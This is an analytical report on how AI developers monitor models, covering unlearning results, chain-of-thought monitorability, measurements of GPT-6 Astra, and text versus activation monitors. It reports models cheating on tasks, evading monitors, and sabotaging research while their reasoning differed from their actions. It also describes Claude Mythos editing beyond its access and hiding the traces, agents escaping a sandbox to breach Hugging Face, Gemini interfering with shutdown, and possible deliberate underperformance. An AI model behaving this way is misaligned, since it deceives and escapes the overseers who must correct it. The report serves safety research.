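Shone and Dunlap's most useful result for safety cases concerns "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. A developer could cite unlearning in an inability case. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that they tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to cyberattacks. On the standard test, the models did little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions the original model had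 got right.

Changes in the neurons helped to explain how the knowledge had stayed hidden. The unlearning methods that score best on the standard test made certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text, which disrupted the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge. In some models, the researchers recovered the lost answers by restoring a small group of altered neurons, while restoring random ones did almost nothing. The researchers did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack, and they did not study Anthropic's commercial models.

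This is a clear case of a model passing a behavioural test for a capability it still had. But the measurement that exposed it used the probabilities of the model's outputs, so it was a better behavioural test and did not involve interpreting neurons. Nanda had predicted that such tests would go a long way. The internal evidence explained why the standard test had failed, after the better test had shown that it did.

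## What changes if models stop writing down their reasoning

Without interpretability, developers can still learn how a model reached its answers, as long as it writes out its reasoning and the text is informative. Reading the text takes no special tools, and that is how OpenAI has learned most of what it knows about why its models act as they do. Measurements from 2026 suggest that the text is becoming less informative.

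### Why written reasoning became the cheap alternative

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called the chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, though all the signatories gave their own views, not their employers'.

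Written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour because of how companies train reasoning models. Developers reward the final answer rather than the reasoning itself, so training puts little pressure on what the reasoning contains. It may include intentions that developers would have penalised in the answer. Models that cheat on a task have often written down their intention to do so, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

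Korbak and colleagues compare written reasoning with activations, which developers do not usually grade directly either. Written reasoning is far easier to read. A monitor can be an ordinary language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for, so nobody has to train a probe or name features. The researchers thought interpretability was promising, but expected it to need further breakthroughs before it became a reliable tool for overseeing AI agents.

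Some tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. While the model produces a single token, information passes through its layers in only one direction, so a model with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence. To build on what the last layer produced, it has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which works as the model's memory. Korbak and colleagues call this necessity and distinguish it from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning on tasks it could do without writing.

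A model that writes down its reasoning only out of habit can lose the habit in training without losing any ability, so habit is a weaker basis for a safety case than a need to write in order to do the task. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's control, would take long planning that the model may need to write down, so a monitor might catch them even after the habit is gone. But some dangerous actions take little thought, and a model could write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. In 2025 nobody knew how much of the monitors' success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit.

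*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists what a developer would have to show before basing a safety case on such monitoring. The model's reasoning must stay readable, or the developer must train another model to translate it into readable text. The developer must also show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought. This gets harder to show as models improve at reasoning without writing it down, even if everything they do write is honest.

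### How the text can stop being informative

Training on outcomes rewards any text that leads to right answers, whether or not people can follow it. Models learn to write from human text and tend to keep writing that way, but with enough further training their reasoning might drift into a shorthand that people can't read. Developers can lose readable reasoning sooner if they grade it, for example to keep it short or inoffensive, because the model then learns to write reasoning that scores well.

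The pressure can also be indirect. Largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may change both. Developers can also add pressure by reading the reasoning to find cheating, fixing the task that allowed it, and training again. After many rounds, they may have kept the training methods that produce cheating they can't see. New architectures could also let a model reason at length in its activations without writing the reasoning down.

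Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues did not ask developers to protect written reasoning in every case, since grading the reasoning might improve safety more than the lost visibility would harm it.

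Measuring how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored is itself a research problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily measured proxies, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needs). Any capable language model can score both using a published prompt. A developer could use these scores to notice a decline in monitorability early, but a clear and complete argument that the model made up after settling on its answer might still score well.

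### OpenAI's measurements of Astra

OpenAI tested monitorability more directly for the GPT-6 Astra system card, using tests that Guan and colleagues designed in 2025. In each test, Astra did a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done.

Some tests introduce a change, such as a hint in the question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. Others concern problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took. In a third kind, the monitor has to detect a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. Because OpenAI knows the right answer in each case, it can count missed cases and false alarms and combine them in one number:

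score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of clean cases cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no clean cases. One that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of clean ones scores 0.72.

OpenAI compared Astra with Sol by giving the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions and answers alone, or everything. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw everything, and also when it saw only the reasoning, for most lengths of reasoning. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions and answers.

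Most of the loss comes from Astra writing less. At the medium reasoning setting, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the evidence had moved from the reasoning to the answer. OpenAI warns that vaguer reasoning does not necessarily mean deliberate concealment.

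OpenAI then prevented Astra from writing any reasoning. The model could still do a far wider range of tasks than its predecessors, including ones where it had to answer immediately with a number and so couldn't work things out elsewhere in the output. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. This ability matters more than the shorter chains of thought, because a developer might restore a lost habit of writing with different training, but if a model no longer needs to write its reasoning to do a task, monitoring that reasoning is no longer dependable for that task.

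OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own reasoning text, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. A model that fails at this is unlikely to be good at disguising its reasoning. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, and reinforcement learning reduced this kind of control more than tenfold.

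Astra did not follow either pattern. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, and its control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Shorter chains are easier to control, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.3% from March, but they can be compared with each other. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly.

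When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since done better in some tests. OpenAI is partly reassured because it found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If Astra can't, it can conceal only the reasoning it can do without writing. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's claim that Astra lacks this ability unjustified. Even if the claim is right, it becomes less reassuring as models learn to do more reasoning without writing.

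### Disagreement about the cause

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported before Astra's release that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that makes it more capable and hides its reasoning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), Pachocki called the report "confused" but gave no details. OpenAI says in the system card that it is fairly confident it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control. But it found that control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

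OpenAI's researchers later studied the models from GPT-5 to Astra. Inc. Russia reports that they traced the loss of transparency partly to the models' growing ability, and also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. This is compatible with the system card, because reasoning can become less transparent without the model gaining more control over it. The researchers cautioned that control over reasoning is an indirect sign of risk. In some tests, models with more control were no better at getting past monitors.

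If saving computing power is part of the cause, developers could reverse part of the loss by using more of it. OpenAI has found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, and is easier to monitor. But the small model then costs more to run and takes longer, which is a serious drawback for a company that answers millions of requests.

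### Similar signs in Claude

Anthropic has also had to revise part of its argument as Claude's abilities grow. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but Anthropic does not consider them strong enough to overturn the first of the eight claims behind its risk rating.

Evidence from April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview shows that a model's written reasoning can fail to match what it does. Anthropic placed the model partway through work that already contained small acts compromising research, and tested whether it would continue them. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a set of forum notes, reports that the later of the two versions tested did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output was much more likely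 than the other models' to differ from its written reasoning. In those cases, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have been misled.

In another case from the same model's testing, an early version gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then removed the traces and described the removal as tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and that a tool for turning activations into words described the act as "cleanup to avoid detection". The researchers could see from the model's actions what it had done, but the internal evidence made an innocent explanation much less plausible. Anthropic calls such episodes extremely rare.

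### How the companies have responded

OpenAI wants to keep written reasoning useful and add other layers to it. It is investigating whether it can reverse the growth in models' control over their written reasoning, and looking for training methods that encourage informative reasoning without also teaching models to disguise it. It has also said it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The alternatives it names include activation monitoring and "confessions".

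OpenAI's current monitoring system combines activation probes with models that read text. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September the system flagged a live breach within 15 minutes, after a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These are good results for the whole system, but they don't show how much the probes contributed and how much the text-reading models did.

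Anthropic has moved further towards monitoring activations, and its interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. The natural language autoencoder takes too much compute to run on all of a model's traffic. Anthropic would need a method that uses less compute for continuous monitoring, and could reserve the autoencoder for traffic that looks suspicious.

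Google DeepMind's researchers have treated written reasoning as useful evidence that needs checking. In their April 2025 plan, they proposed interpretability as one way to test whether a model's explanation matches its computation, and thought that even weak methods would help. Later, when Gemini interfered with a shutdown, their interpretability team read its reasoning before trying anything more elaborate, and found the cause that way. The team also warned that existing interpretability methods work poorly on long chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence by checking whether white-box methods also pick out the words that a text monitor rates as important.

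### Text monitors against activation monitors

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini is the fullest direct comparison of probes and language models described so far, because the researchers ran both on the same prompts. The probes used far less compute but missed more of the attacks rewritten to avoid detection. Combining the two kept most of the compute saving without making more errors.

These results carry over only partly to monitoring a model's intentions. The prompts contained the whole attack, so a model reading the text had everything it needed. Hidden intentions may not appear in the text at all, which favours monitoring activations. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled prompts, and nobody has a comparable collection of real, unspoken plans to deceive. A probe trained on staged examples might respond to features of the staging rather than to deception.

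A text monitor can detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, and can quote the sentence that triggered the alarm so that a person can judge it. A probe covers every token, even when the model writes no reasoning, but it returns only a score for the property it learned. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor that raises many false alarms is useful if the developer can easily have the model try the action again.

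A simple calculation shows how the value of an activation monitor depends on the text. Let *q* be the share of incidents in which the model's reasoning reveals the problem, *a* the share of those that a text monitor catches, and *b* the share it catches from actions alone in the remaining incidents. Its overall detection rate is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose *a* is 95%, *b* is 40%, an activation monitor would catch 60% of the incidents the text monitor misses, and the developer requires monitoring to catch at least 80% of all incidents. These numbers and the requirement are invented.

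| Situation | Text monitor alone | With activation monitor | Role of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reveals 90% of incidents | 89.5% | 95.8% | Supporting |
| Reasoning reveals 30% of incidents | 56.5% | 82.6% | Necessary |
| Reasoning reveals 30%, but actions alone reveal 75% of the rest | 81% | 92.4% | Supporting |

The activation monitor is no better in the second row than in the first, but it becomes necessary because the text got worse. In the third row, better monitoring of actions makes the activation monitor supporting again, though neither the reasoning nor interpretability has improved. The example depends on the activation monitor doing equally well whether or not the text is informative, which no one has established for deception.

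### Whether better behavioural testing could fill the gap

OpenAI's results for Astra support the third row for many kinds of harm. A monitor can detect that a model deleted a customer's files without any evidence of why, and OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without the model's reasoning. Containment also works without knowledge of motives. If models stopped writing down their reasoning, a company that mainly fears such visible damage would have reason to watch their actions more closely.

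Developers can also make tests more realistic, so that they depend less on knowing whether the model recognises a test. OpenAI took real coding conversations, had Astra produce the next step with simulated tools, and asked a judge to pick the real version from each pair. The judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A model may have trouble recognising tests this close to real work. The study of unlearned models showed that a better-designed question can reveal an ability that a standard test misses.

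This argument is much weaker for deliberate underperformance. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, or produces mediocre safety research, its actions look the same whether it tried and failed or held back. OpenAI concedes that actions alone cannot show conclusively which happened. More realistic tests would help only if the model did its best whenever it believed the work was real, but a model trying to hinder safety research would have the strongest reason to hold back on real work.

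Losing written reasoning would also make behavioural tests less reliable. Testers rely largely on the chain of thought to learn that a model suspects it is being tested, and they then give its good behaviour less weight. Apollo Research discounted Astra's low rates of misbehaviour partly for this reason, and could not check GPT-5.6 Sol for the same suspicion because it had no access to that model's reasoning. If future models stop writing down such suspicions, the same tests will produce the same low rates without this warning sign, and the results will look more convincing. Anthropic's audits have already found unwritten suspicion in a model's activations, so evidence from activations could replace the warning sign.

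Investigating incidents would also become harder. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped lead the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Infobae quotes him as writing that the inquiry would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Investigators would still have had the agents' messages and actions, but less evidence of why the agents attacked.

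Some claims would therefore need internal evidence well before others. All three companies make inability arguments, and reading a model's reasoning is now one of the main ways to check that it did not hold back in its tests. OpenAI is especially exposed because it also relies on written reasoning to grade Astra's alignment and to investigate what its probes flag. Anthropic has more experience of using activations for these purposes. Google DeepMind could still defend its misuse safeguards much as it does now, because they mostly concern what users ask for, but its plan for misaligned models would have the same gap.

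Interpretability may not yet be able to replace written reasoning as evidence of safety. Even with the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's automated auditor usually failed to find a planted objective. If written reasoning stops providing useful evidence before interpretability methods improve, the companies could pay for longer reasoning, restrict the work they give to models, or make weaker claims about safety.
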